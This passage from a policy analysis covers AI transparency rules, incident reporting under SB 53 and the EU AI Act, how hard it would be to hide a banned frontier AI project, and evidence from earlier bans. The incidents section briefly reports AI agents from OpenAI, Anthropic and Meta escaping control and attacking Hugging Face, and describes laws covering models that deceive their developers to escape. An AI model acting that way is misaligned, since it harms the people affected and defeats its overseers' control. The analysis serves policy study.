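The EU's rules have produced clearer examples of nominal compliance. Besides the four training-data summaries, Blankvoort and colleagues graded a similar document that Microsoft published for its Phi-4 model. They scored each document on up to 242 points of detail. The Swiss summary received an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, while Microsoft's document received a D and an F. In response to a question about whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

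The large companies had some excuse for publishing nothing by January, since the EU couldn't yet fine them and had given them until August 2027 for models released before August 2025. But the duty already applied to newer models. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) suggests a reason for delay that would remain after the grace period. A developer that reveals its training data may expose itself to copyright or privacy claims, which could cost more than breaking the disclosure rule.

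Smaller publishers often add little more than a sentence about the law. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined 1,394 pages on Hugging Face that refer to the AI Act, about a month after EU enforcement began. On 1,128 of them (81 percent), the reference was mostly a short statement about who was responsible for compliance, with no explanation of how anyone had complied. The study would have missed any publishers who may comply without naming the Act.

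Developers can also show compliance by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, as Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have done. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public bodies, rated the openness of 39 models and found almost no difference between the average scores of signatories (27.6) and the rest (26.3). Signatories explained better how to use their models but revealed less about training data and computation. The comparison is a poor measure of the Code's effect, because the other group contained more open-weight models, which developers have to document in order to release. An earlier survey, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), also found little effect from the Code, but it appeared before the EU could impose penalties.

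Training-data summaries mainly help people enforce copyright and privacy rights. A developer could publish an excellent summary and still release a dangerous model, so poor compliance with this duty is weak evidence about catastrophic risk.

### Incidents and the duty to report them

All these studies measure documents. To find out whether a law reduces the damage AI does, researchers would also need a reliable count of incidents, including those that companies would prefer not to mention. The reporting laws are far from providing one, as the best-known incident of 2026 showed.

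When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI disclosed its own role. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents joined the attack, but a state emergency official told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Pho (2026) explains in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Newsom had signed SB 53 after vetoing the broader SB 1047. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and those didn't trigger the law either.

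*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why some incidents need not be reported. The Californian, New York and Illinois laws recognise the same four types of reportable incident. Three of these types require actual injury or damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company would often have to investigate thoroughly to know whether these conditions applied, although reports are meant to prompt that kind of investigation.

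Arnold and Llerena also describe how reporting rules can backfire. If a company has to report only when it carries out a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for assessments, the company can avoid reporting by assessing less. One of SB 53's duties resembles this. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, the largest developers send the state summaries of "any assessment" they have made of internal risk, normally every three months. A company that made no assessments would therefore have nothing to summarise. There is no sign that any company has done this, but outsiders would find it hard to tell.

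The same summaries may also be the law's most important effect on practice. Before 2026, developers had no legal duty to tell California how risky their unreleased models were. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists similar private reports under New York's law and the EU's Code. If the reports contain enough detail, officials should know more than they did under voluntary disclosure. The public won't see these reports, and even SB 53's incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes.

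European officials have begun to demand more information than companies volunteer. In the first year that the EU's duties applied, the AI Office mostly held what it called "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

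Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents, and the uncertainty may have encouraged disclosure in at least one case. OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the EU that the Act may not have required (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company that isn't sure whether it has to report has good reason to do so.

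California is also moving beyond disclosure. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory standards. The state's politicians evidently didn't think they had already dealt with AI by passing SB 53, a weak law. But the attack on Hugging Face came between SB 53 and Newsom's order, and it might have led to the same order even without the law.

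## Whether forbidden AI development can stay hidden

Critics who say a ban would drive AI underground assume that dangerous work could continue there. That depends on whether a dangerous project can be small enough to hide from governments.

Whether developers need secrecy also depends on where the ban applies. If one country bans the work, only developers who stay there need to hide it. Under an international limit, everyone doing the work would need to hide it, and most research on detection is about this case.

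### What a frontier developer needs

A frontier developer needs specialised chips above all. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Josh You estimated the world's stock of these chips in May 2026 at the equivalent of around 20 million Nvidia H100s. The total must be higher now, since the capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI.

A few companies own most of these chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) puts the US share of the world total at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the EU's at 5 percent.

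The chips need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The largest sites are far bigger than that. These are Epoch AI's estimates from November 2026, with a large Chinese site from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) for comparison:

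| Data centre | H100-equivalents | Power for computing (MW) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,112,000 | 946 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1,019,000 | 824 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 769,000 | 636 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 81,000 | 170 |

For scale, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

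A single training run needs much less than a whole site of this kind. An H100 running at about 40 percent of its rated speed at 16-bit precision performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, would occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, which is under 3 percent of Colossus 2.

### What governments can see

Chip production is the easiest part of AI development to monitor. According to Akimitsu, one firm does close to 90 percent of the advanced packaging that AI chips require. Three firms make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today and probably will be for some years. If inspectors couldn't track new chips, governments could stop production altogether.

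Chips already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, use Epoch AI data in which 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents have a known corporate owner. Another 1.1 million are in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. They expect investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million untraced.

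Epoch AI locates AI chips by combining satellite images with building permits and company statements. By September, its public map covered 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to its *AI data centers*. A government could find at least this much, because it also has customs files, electricity records and spies. The Horinger estimate shows that outsiders can measure a large site in China without being let in.

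Smaller data centres are harder to detect. Epoch AI finds sites below 100 megawatts harder to locate, and Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. They rely on a classifier by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above that size in its test sample and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and they acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. But smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are many more of them. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

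Engineers and technicians can also reveal a hidden project when they change jobs, talk about their work, or report what they have seen. Scher and Thiergart judge that governments could use human intelligence, including whistleblowers and official interviews, within a year. This source also becomes less effective as projects shrink, because a small site has fewer people who could report it.

None of this shows what the chips are doing. A satellite image of Colossus 2 can't show whether they are training a forbidden model or running a chatbot for customers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, call AI a technology that "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles. They are right about AI's capabilities, but large data centres are easier to count than they suggest.

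### How the target shrinks

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computation required falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a capability that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/6ᵗ after *t* years. The table applies this to a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today, using the same assumptions about H100s as before. The last column assumes that a ban slows the decline to a factor of two each year.

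| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s for 100 days | H100s if gains slow to twofold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 | 14,000 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 | 7,200 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 | 3,600 |

After about seven months at the sixfold rate, the run needs fewer than the 10,000 chips that satellites can reliably find. After three years, it needs a cluster that many universities could afford. To keep that capability from spreading, a monitor would have to lower the legal limit every year and search a rapidly growing number of buildings.

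The first row may also overstate how many chips a forbidden copy of a 2026 Claude model would already need, since most of those models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Kaplan.

The table may exaggerate the problem. The rate is uncertain, and CNAS has estimated that the cost of training a given capability falls only about fourfold a year, or 1,000-fold in five years. Some algorithms work well only at large scale, so a small project may not get the full benefit. Developers also need chips for experiments before the final training run, and to run many copies of the finished model afterward.

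A ban that covered research as well as large training runs might slow the trend. If the trend slowed to twofold a year, the run would stay above the satellite limit for about a year and a half instead of seven months. Nobody knows whether twofold is realistic. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the effect of research bans to future work, and the AI Futures Project says it hasn't settled the closely related question of how much software progress would slow without large experiments. A research ban would be harder to enforce than a limit on training, since some of the work needs few chips. But it could still help by stopping the legal industry from publishing methods that a hidden project could use.

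### Proposals for checking a limit

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying an international agreement. They divide the work into three tasks: preventing violations at monitored sites, making sure new chips go to those sites, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. The proposals concentrate on the first task, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain manageable as the legal limit falls. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first.

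The strictest of the eight is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Owners would have to move their chips into sites that inspectors can enter. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, owners would have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. Owners could still run existing AI services on chips that passed the checks.

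Al Ramiah and colleagues would set a higher limit of 10²⁵ operations, while Aguirre and a group led by Miotti would both set it at 10²⁷. The highest limit is 1,000 times the lowest, a gap that progress at the sixfold rate would close in a little under four years. A capability that today requires a run at the highest limit would therefore fit under the lowest one by late 2030.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, proposes six layers of verification, so that a cheat would have to defeat several independent checks. It would look for undeclared clusters using satellite and aerial images, inspections of suspicious sites, and records from companies that supply data-centre equipment. They warn that developers are getting better at spreading training across many smaller clusters, which makes inspections less effective. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute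 (MIRI) argues in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, however, that such a network would need tens of thousands of locations, each visited by technicians, and that its operators could never be sure that none of the technicians would report it. MIRI supports a halt to frontier development, so it has an interest in showing that one could work.

The AI Futures Project takes a different approach in *AI 2040*, a scenario it published in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China jointly control the chip supply, open their data centres to each other's auditors and raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same pace. Companies keep building data centres. *AI 2040* argues that hidden projects fall further behind as the monitored stock of chips grows, because algorithms leak to them but chips don't. In *Plan A*, a follow-up post on open questions,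 the project acknowledges an objection from Tom Davidson, who calls this extra capacity "dry tinder" because companies could quickly use it for the research the deal had held back if the deal collapsed.

Verification looks affordable. A podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox puts the initial hardware for this plan at single-digit billions of dollars, adding perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. But the monitoring technology doesn't fully exist yet, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says it would take one to two years to get ready.

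### How much could escape notice

The published estimates measure slightly different things. Here they are as shares of the world's computing capacity, converted at a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents:

| Estimate | Share of capacity | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Koopmanschap and Barten: hidden sites they can't rule out | 0.05–0.5% | 10,000–100,000 |
| Koopmanschap and Barten: rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster | about 5% | about 1 million |
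| AI Futures Project: what China could divert without clear evidence reaching the US | 0.1–1.4% | 20,000–280,000 |
| Astral Codex Ten: existing chips that investigators couldn't trace | 1.5% | 300,000 |
| Rodriguez and Cox: capacity outside large sites that owners can declare | about 1% | 200,000 |

The last three rows all describe the AI Futures Project's plan, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The project's range is an 80 percent interval, as quoted in a reader's comment on *Plan A*. For this range, the project assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States enforces the deal competently. The post also says that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

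Smuggling gives some reason to doubt the low figures. The low end of Epoch AI's estimate for chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 290,000 H100-equivalents, about 2 percent of the roughly 15 million that then existed (the total is from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*). Even that is above the top of the AI Futures Project's range. The comparison isn't quite fair, because American officials had no right to inspect Chinese data centres, which a treaty would give them. But it suggests that the low figures depend heavily on the treaty being carried out "competently".

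Even one percent of today's chip stock is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, seven times what the 10²⁶ run needs. So hidden projects on the scale of these estimates could probably reproduce models like today's if they had the staff and the methods. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic because it asks how long a hidden project would take to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's estimate as more than a decade.

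That answer depends on how much a shortage of chips slows research. The project's best guess is that an intelligence explosion would take six times as long with a tenth of the computing power, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8 times. If a fully equipped developer needed a year and a half, one with a tenth of the chips would need nine years, with an interval of about five to twelve.

Researchers have done much less work on how long detection would take, though the time available matters as much as the size of the project. Suppose investigators have a 20 percent chance each year of discovering a hidden project. They would have an 89 percent chance of finding it within ten years, but only a 36 percent chance within two. They would therefore probably catch a project that needed ten years, but probably miss it if better algorithms cut that time to two.

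In the break-even calculation, a ban backfires only if a hidden share this small is extremely dangerous. If 1.4 percent of activity goes underground and everyone else obeys a complete ban, the hidden work must become about 71 times as risky to cancel the benefit. If the rule only cuts the risk of the remaining work by 30 percent, 22 times is enough. Such multiples seem implausible for ordinary software, but less so if one uncontrolled superintelligence would be a catastrophe whoever built it, and if the people in hiding had less time for safety and nobody to check their work. In the models of hidden progress, mere suspicion of such a project may also lead others to abandon restraint.

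### A small group, a company and a state

A small group couldn't secretly train a frontier model today, because it couldn't get the tens of thousands of chips required. It could modify an open-weight model, which takes far fewer. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training of existing models, which about 30 H100s could reach in 100 days. Koopmanschap and Barten see little prospect of finding even 100 chips by their power use, since millions of commercial customers use as much electricity. A ban on frontier training works against such groups mainly by keeping others from building and releasing dangerous models.

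A company may own a million chips, but the government knows its address, its staff can report it, and prosecutors can reach its executives. It is more likely to break the rules by doing a forbidden run inside a declared data centre, where the run would look the same as legal work from outside. To detect this, inspectors would need access to the chips or to records of what ran on them. Inspectors who relied on the company's knowledge could miss activity that the company itself hadn't noticed. In July, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice what its own agents were doing.

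A state can refuse access, guard its sites and punish people who talk. Foreign governments can still use satellites without its permission, but aerial surveillance and electricity records mostly require its cooperation. Partly for this reason, several proposals include challenge inspections, and the think tank IFP advises American intelligence agencies to develop their own means of monitoring AI computing. These checks matter most when an agreement begins. If all new chips go to monitored sites, a state can hide only what it set aside beforehand, and long public negotiations would give it more time to do that.

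Detecting a hidden project wouldn't by itself stop it. Koopmanschap and Barten don't cover how governments should respond to a violation, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. A state with a lot of declared computing capacity may not need to hide anything. The AI Futures Project estimates that China could hide perhaps 1 percent of the world's computing capacity, but China has about 15 percent and could use all of it by openly leaving the agreement.

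## Bans on other technologies

Nobody has yet banned frontier AI, so every estimate of how much banned work could be hidden is a forecast. But governments have restricted many other things, and in some cases researchers have measured where the activity went. Opponents of bans usually cite alcohol Prohibition, while supporters cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A fairer comparison includes one or two cases of each type of restriction, regardless of outcome: the loss of a product, a ban on sales, a limit on access, a weapons treaty, an export control and a research pause.

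### The painkiller that wouldn't crush

In August 2010 the drug company Purdue Pharma stopped shipping the original version of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, and replaced it with a version that was harder to abuse. The original released its active ingredient, oxycodone, over twelve hours, but anyone who crushed the pill could snort or inject the whole dose at once. The new pill turned gummy instead. This wasn't a ban, since Purdue made the change itself with the approval of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But it is the best-measured case of substitution, because a popular drug of abuse disappeared from the whole country within months while the people who wanted it remained.

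Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared heroin deaths across states. If the new pill drove people to heroin, deaths should have risen most where OxyContin misuse had been most common, and they did. Heroin deaths followed nearly the same path in states with high and low misuse until 2010, then diverged. For each extra percentage point of the population that had misused OxyContin before the change, a state had about 2.2 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people in 2013. The average heroin death rate before the change was about 1 per 100,000. Applied to the whole country, the estimates would explain as much as 80 percent of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013.

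*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) used a statistical test to find the month when the trend in heroin deaths most likely changed. The result was September 2010, one month after the reformulation. Shipments of seven other opioids showed no downturn that quarter, so a general crackdown on painkillers is an unlikely explanation.

Neither team found that total deaths rose. Alpert and colleagues found no net effect on overdose deaths, because the extra heroin deaths roughly offset a fall in deaths from other opioids, though they measured that fall imprecisely. Evans and colleagues write that a heroin death replaced each opioid death prevented, but their test only failed to rule out one-for-one replacement. More usefully, they also compared states by how much heroin was already around. After the change, combined deaths grew more slowly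 in states with heavy oxycodone use but little heroin, and if anything slightly faster in states with plenty of both.

Both studies treated OxyContin as the main source of abusable oxycodone. *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (Zhang and Guth, 2021) used better sales data, which The Washington Post had obtained through a court order. From 2006 to 2012, OxyContin made up only 3 percent of the oxycodone pills sold in the United States, or about 20 percent by strength. The rest were mostly generic pills that people could still crush. In cities where OxyContin misuse had been high, generics replaced about 68 percent of the lost OxyContin sales. Heroin deaths later rose in places with heavy exposure to generics rather than to OxyContin, and the rise wasn't statistically significant until 2012. When Zhang and Guth left generics out of the calculation, they got the earlier studies' result.

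Alpert and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They controlled for general painkiller misuse and still found that heroin deaths followed OxyContin misuse. But the national survey they used included a question about OxyContin by name and none about generic oxycodone, so their control is imprecise.

Evidence from West Virginia gives the sceptics some support. Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, tested which date best explained the growing share of the state's overdose deaths that involved heroin or fentanyl. The third quarter of 2011, when shipments of oxycodone and hydrocodone pills peaked, fitted slightly better than August 2010, though the study covers only one state. Even if the later date is right, people still seem to have turned to illegal drugs as pills became scarce, but the cause would be a broad fall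 in supply rather than the loss of one brand.

A panel of FDA advisers weighed much of this evidence in 2020. The Los Angeles Times' *Revamped OxyContin hasn’t curbed abuse and overdoses, experts say* (2020) reports that they voted that the new pill had probably reduced snorting and injecting, but that nobody had shown a fall in overall abuse or in overdoses.

So in the first few years, the change looks more futile than perverse in its effect on deaths. But it could have increased them. Evans and colleagues estimate that about 0.15 percent of people who misuse painkillers die of an overdose each year, against 0.5 percent of heroin users, which gives a *k* of about 3.3 in the break-even calculation. If the new pill had cut the risk by 20 percent for everyone who stayed with painkillers, the benefit would have been cancelled if 8 percent of users had switched to heroin.

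The long-term effects look worse. In *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (2020), Powell and Pacula found that states with more OxyContin misuse before 2010 later had larger increases in fentanyl deaths and in total overdose deaths. They argue that the new heroin users helped illegal drug markets grow. If they are right, the reformulation backfired in the full sense, by raising total overdose deaths. But the objection about generics also applies here, and fentanyl reached some regions years before others for reasons largely unrelated to OxyContin.

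### Prohibition

The United States banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks from January 1920 to December 1933, though drinking remained legal. Nobody kept sales figures for the illegal trade, so economists have to infer alcohol consumption from its consequences.

In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel use death rates, mental-health records and crime statistics to estimate that drinking first fell to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose within several years to 60 or 70 percent. It stayed at about that level just after repeal and took years more to recover fully. The lack of a jump at repeal could mean that the ban had little effect by the end, or that it had changed people's habits.

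Researchers disagree about how much of the fall the law caused. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it. Deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking often causes, had already dropped before 1920. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, used state-level data and found that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis deaths by 10 to 20 percent, while earlier state bans had made hardly any difference. However, Law and Marks (2020), in *Did Early Twentieth‐Century Alcohol Prohibition Affect Mortality?*, found that the state bans significantly reduced deaths, after correcting for the date when each state began enforcement and for counties that were already dry.

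The best-known harm is poisoning. Industrial alcohol stayed legal, and the government exempted it from tax if manufacturers added enough toxic chemicals to make it undrinkable. Bootleggers stole it, tried to distil the poison out and sold the result. Officials knew this and called for more poison, deliberately raising *k* in the break-even calculation in the hope of lowering *q*.

The death toll is much less certain than most accounts suggest. The Saturday Evening Post's *Would the Government Deliberately Poison 10,000 Prohibition Violators?* (2019) traces the usual figure of 10,000 to a book by Edward Behr and says no one seems to know how he arrived at it. National Geographic's *Americans knew their booze was poisoned* repeats the figure as fact. Figures for New York City also conflict. A History News Network article gives 400 deaths in 1926 and 700 in 1927, while Snopes, citing Behr, gives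 750 by 1926.

Cirrhosis killed about 7 in every 100,000 Americans a year during Prohibition. If the ban kept that rate 10 to 20 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, it prevented roughly 13,000 to 29,000 deaths in fourteen years. This rough calculation suggests that the poisonings alone didn't make Prohibition backfire, even if they killed 10,000 people.

During Prohibition, the recorded homicide rate rose from about 7 per 100,000 in 1920 to nearly 10 in 1933, then fell. If gang violence over alcohol caused all of the increase, the killings could have offset the lives saved from liver disease. But part of the increase appeared only because several violent states joined the national death records during those years.

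Repeal gives a cleaner comparison, since counties legalised alcohol at different times. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2017), in *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, found that infant mortality rose by 4.0 percent in counties that legalised alcohol and by 4.7 percent in neighbouring dry counties. They estimated that repeal may have caused 26,960 infant deaths by 1939. In a 2020 paper, they concluded that repeal most likely raised deaths from all causes combined. These results aren't experimental, and a county's choice to legalise alcohol may have coincided with other changes in its health. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the popular belief that Prohibition was simply a disaster for public health, though they don't measure the crime, corruption and lost tax revenue it caused.

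### Age checks on pornography sites

In January 2023 Louisiana began requiring pornography sites to check that visitors were adults, and by the end of 2025 about half of the American states had similar laws. Pornhub, the largest site to comply, checked ages in Louisiana but blocked visitors in most of the other states with such laws. Some of its biggest competitors, which operate from abroad, neither checked ages nor blocked visitors.

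Lang, Listyg and colleagues measured the effect of age-verification laws in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025). They compared each state that had a law with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of states that had no such law and whose Google searches had previously moved in the same way. They registered the analysis in advance and ran it in many variants to avoid picking the most striking result. Three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub had fallen by 51 percent. Searches for XVideos, a large site that didn't comply, had risen by 48 percent, and searches for VPNs by 24 percent.

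These percentages have different starting points, so they don't mean that nearly everyone who left Pornhub went to XVideos. They also measure searches, not visits. The most serious limitation is that Google's data can't separate minors from adults. Many adults probably left because they didn't want to show identification to a pornography site, and their leaving doesn't show whether the laws protected children. A child who would have come across Pornhub by accident may now see no pornography, but a determined teenager can find another site within a minute.

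The laws could still have made things worse for people who moved to other sites. Pornhub removed millions of videos from unverified uploaders in 2020, after reports that some showed child abuse. Sites that ignore one law may be lax about others. Nobody has measured what these new visitors saw there, so, as with Italy's block on ChatGPT, there is good evidence of evasion but none about harm.

### Two weapons treaties

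The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft and signed the treaty, but at about the same time it began expanding its biological weapons work into a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Much of this work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that looked from outside like a civilian drug and vaccine business.

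Even a fatal accident didn't expose the programme. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists disagreed about whom to believe. A team under the biologist Matthew Meselson could investigate only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Their paper, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site on a single day. By then a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, had defected to Britain, and President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the programme existed.

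The Biological Weapons Convention failed to stop the Soviet programme, but that doesn't show that it backfired. The programme was decades older than the treaty, and the United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, so the treaty didn't disarm the Soviet Union's main rival. A better argument that the convention did harm is that it left room for suspicion because it didn't require regular visits to check compliance. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured former weapons sites in the United States and found nothing. Regular visits might have led him to question that assumption fifteen years earlier, though his superiors may not have cared what the visits showed.

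The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while every other member promises never to acquire them. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but today nine have it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea violated it before announcing its withdrawal.

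Kennedy's warning is a poor baseline, because he was arguing for arms control and had reason to be gloomy. The countries that join such a treaty may also be the ones that didn't want nuclear weapons anyway. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to account for this by estimating how inclined each government was to accept such treaties in general, and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller gives much of the credit to the threat of American sanctions, which he argues deterred countries that depended on the United States from ever starting a weapons program. The two explanations are compatible, since a treaty makes it clearer what the sanctions are for.

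Inspection helped, but less than the contrast between the two treaties might suggest. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency originally checked only the material and sites that a country had declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre while Iraqi scientists worked on a bomb in other buildings on the same site. They did better in North Korea, where their samples showed in 1992 that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006.

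After Iraq, the agency drew up stronger rules that let inspectors take environmental samples and visit undeclared sites in countries that accept the rules. The older inspections were still useful because a country that can't secretly divert fuel from a declared reactor has to build a second, hidden supply chain, which takes years and gives foreign spies more to find.

Physical differences between the weapons matter at least as much. A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large, unusual plants, whereas anthrax can be grown in the same fermenters used to make vaccines. After 1991, United Nations inspectors in Iraq had powers that no treaty gives, and they still took four years to get the country to admit that it had made biological weapons. Their best clue was that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium, far more than its hospitals could have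 used. Adding inspectors to the 1972 convention would have made cheating harder, but it wouldn't have made a biological programme as easy to detect as a nuclear one.

### Encryption made weak for export

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign communications. American companies could generally sell abroad only products limited to 40-bit keys for encrypting data and 512-bit RSA keys for setting up connections. A 40-bit key has only about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, found one in eight days by trying possible values on borrowed computers.

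Foreign customers could get encryption elsewhere. A 1999 survey by George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The export rule covered software but not books, so volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of PGP, a strong American encryption program, and legally put the program online. The government relaxed most of the limits in January 2000.

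By then web servers and browsers all over the world contained the weak "export" options, and many kept them for another fifteen years. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept traffic between a browser and a website could force the connection to use a 512-bit export key, then break the key in a few hours with about $100 of rented computing power. More than a third of servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable.

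Logjam, a similar attack on a different way of agreeing on keys, followed two months later. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues report spending a week on calculations for a single 512-bit number, after which they could break an individual connection in about a minute. Because so many servers used that number, the calculations exposed 7 percent of the million most popular websites that offered encrypted connections.

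Of these cases, encryption has the most direct link between a rule and a new danger. The damage occurred because companies obeyed the law rather than evading it. They built a weaker product, which left American users exposed too. Programmers share the blame, since FREAK also relied on browsers that accepted weak keys they hadn't requested.

It is harder to tell whether the controls caused more harm than good, because the researchers demonstrated the attacks but didn't document criminals using them, and the intelligence that the United States gained in the 1990s is secret. The case does show that a rule's side effects can long outlast the rule. A study of the encryption controls done in 2005, for example, would have missed the worst of them.

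### Research pauses

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. The pause was voluntary, so it wasn't regulation. It held until February 1975, when attendees at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety measures. Binding rules for federally funded laboratories followed in 1976.

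Historians usually count the pause as a success, since no laboratory is known to have defied it. But it was easy to keep, because few laboratories could do the experiments at the time, most of them depended on the same funders, and it lasted only seven months. No illness is known to have come from recombinant bacteria, which may mean that the precautions worked or that the danger was small to begin with. The NIH, the American health research agency, relaxed its rules within a few years because most scientists had come to believe that the danger was small.

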